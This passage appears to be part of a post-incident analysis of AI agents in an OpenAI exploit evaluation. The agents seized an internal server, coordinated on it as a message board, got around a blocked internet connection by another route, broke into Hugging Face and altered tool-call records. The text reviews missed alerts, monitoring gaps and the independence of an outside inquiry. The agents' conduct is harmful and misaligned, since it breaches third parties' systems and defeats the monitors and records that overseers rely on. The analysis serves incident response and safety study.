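| 27 June | A program was scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections | Agents taking ExploitGym were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network | Advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Heavy activity by agents had made Artifactory unavailable | Somebody had gained administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, revoked agents' credentials and restricted requests; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
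| 19 July | Unusual requests involved accounts linked to Artifactory | An ExploitGym run was behaving unexpectedly, with no apparent link to Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluation and found the link the next day |

On 27 June, the monitoring worked and the responders' diagnosis was largely right, but the staff on call then wrongly decided it was safe to continue. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June, and they kept using it until the outage on 4 July.

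The test may have misled them, because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software and a scan for open connections could look like part of the job. An anomaly score based on earlier ExploitGym runs might have been low for the same reason. A fixed rule about targets would have been more useful, because each agent had one assigned target and none was assigned OpenAI's research network. It would also raise fewer false alarms than a general search for unusual behaviour, which can easily produce a hundred for every real problem.

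The response on 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI replaced the server, closed the known weakness, reported it to Artifactory's developer and preserved the old server's storage. However, it treated the incident mainly as a break-in on one server. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about it or didn't grasp its importance. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. The agents found new ways to do both soon after the evaluations resumed.

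All three alerts concerned the same server and, as OpenAI later established, the same test. If each alert had automatically shown earlier alerts about that server or test, the responders on 5 July would have seen the message board in the first entry. All three also came on a weekend. OpenAI doesn't say whether this affected the decisions, but it would be worth checking who was available to stop a test.

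OpenAI's report describes no alert from 8 to 13 July, when the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The problem then seems to have been a missing signal, which calls for better monitoring, whereas on 27 June OpenAI needed a better rule for when to stop. OpenAI may have had the data for an alert. On 9 July, two days before the break-in, its network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another route. A log entry for the blocked attempt would have shown that an agent was trying to leave its test environment.

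The alert on 19 July led to a quick response, but only because agents had by then attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says these actions weren't part of the chain of events that led to the compromise of Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

#### Hugging Face's alarm reached nobody on call

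Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with its own anomaly detection. A language model sorts the alerts from its security tools, and several weak signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face says in its disclosure that it has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The change suggests that the earlier signal didn't reach staff quickly enough. Anzenna reports that Hugging Face's tools had combined the alerts into "a coherent attack signal" but didn't raise its priority, so the system never called the person on duty. Noze says instead that nothing combined the alerts during the attack. Anzenna's account fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure that combining signals exposed the attack.

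If the tools failed to combine the signals, Hugging Face needs better detection, but if they combined them and alerted nobody, a simple rule about who to wake would have helped more. Anzenna notes that Hugging Face hasn't published the time of the combined signal, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the delay was avoidable. They could have done so if a risk score had been stored with the times of the last action, the score itself and the first human response.

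OpenAI has since tested another safeguard on runs from the incident. Its coding product Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The result is encouraging, but the runs were already known to be harmful, so the test can't measure how often the reviewer would interrupt harmless ones.

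### How independent was the outside inquiry?

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on the terms on 29 July. The researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The inquiry covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI chose these dates because a model gained administrator access to Artifactory on the first and the attack on Hugging Face effectively ended on the last. They left out the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in the following week. The researchers also saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

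OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the researchers' private version, and withheld some numbers to protect intellectual property. It also commented on the report's emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

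The inquiry can reasonably be called independent. METR took no payment for it, and the researchers read the agents' unedited reasoning and reached their own conclusions. They published the weaknesses in their data and persuaded OpenAI to provide more data. Their findings also differ from OpenAI's on a point that is uncomfortable for the company. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool calls affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs, but they are hard to reconcile.

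OpenAI supplied the data, the model that analysed it and the credits to run that model. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the internal model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had shut down. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that while editing the report they kept in mind that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell what a researcher without this concern would have written.

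The inquiry made its own judgement of the agents' behaviour, but its access to evidence was not independent. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for what responders concluded after each alert, including the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

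A stronger inquiry would let the investigators choose the dates, take their own copies of the logs, and read the messages in which staff discussed each alert. OpenAI could still protect trade secrets, but an outside person could settle disputes over what to remove. Hugging Face's logs are valuable partly because OpenAI did not control what they contained or whether they were published.

### What the records answered

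| Question | Best evidence | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agents broke in? | Two matching credentials, a shared storage account and OpenAI's hostname | Whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI alone |
| Which agents took part? | Messages matched with transcripts | Agents that never used the main message board |
| Which credentials did they use? | Files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face's record of rotations | How many exposed credentials the agents found and tried in total |
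| What did they do at Hugging Face? | Logs from the Modal customer's sandbox, checked against Hugging Face's own | Actions missing from both |
| Why did they do it? | Reasoning in the transcripts | Whether the reasoning was accurate, and how far training caused the behaviour |
| Did anyone notice in time? | OpenAI's three alerts and Hugging Face's anomaly detection | Why OpenAI let the test continue, and when Hugging Face's combined signal appeared |
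| Can investigators trust the transcripts? | Comparison with the message board | Whether subtler falsifications escaped notice |
| Why did many agents stop at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July? | None | The cause, though the researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs |

Even 1,300 transcripts don't show why some of the agents stopped, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. If somebody at OpenAI ended these runs, there should be a record of who did so and why, and if an automatic process did, its log should contain the reason. Neither record is in the researchers' data, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the attack slowed down because of a safeguard or by luck.

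Schneier asks why OpenAI isn't facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecutor would presumably have to show what people at OpenAI knew and intended, so the agents' transcripts would be of limited help. Responders' notes from 27 June and 5 July would be more relevant, but they aren't public.

Gaps in the evidence also made the clean-up larger. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the agents had scattered code from the test across Hugging Face's systems. Responders couldn't always distinguish it from real malicious code, so they rebuilt every system they had doubts about, which was about a third of the company's infrastructure. A timeline linking each file to the step that created it might have spared some of those systems, but only if Hugging Face had trusted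 the intruders' own logs.
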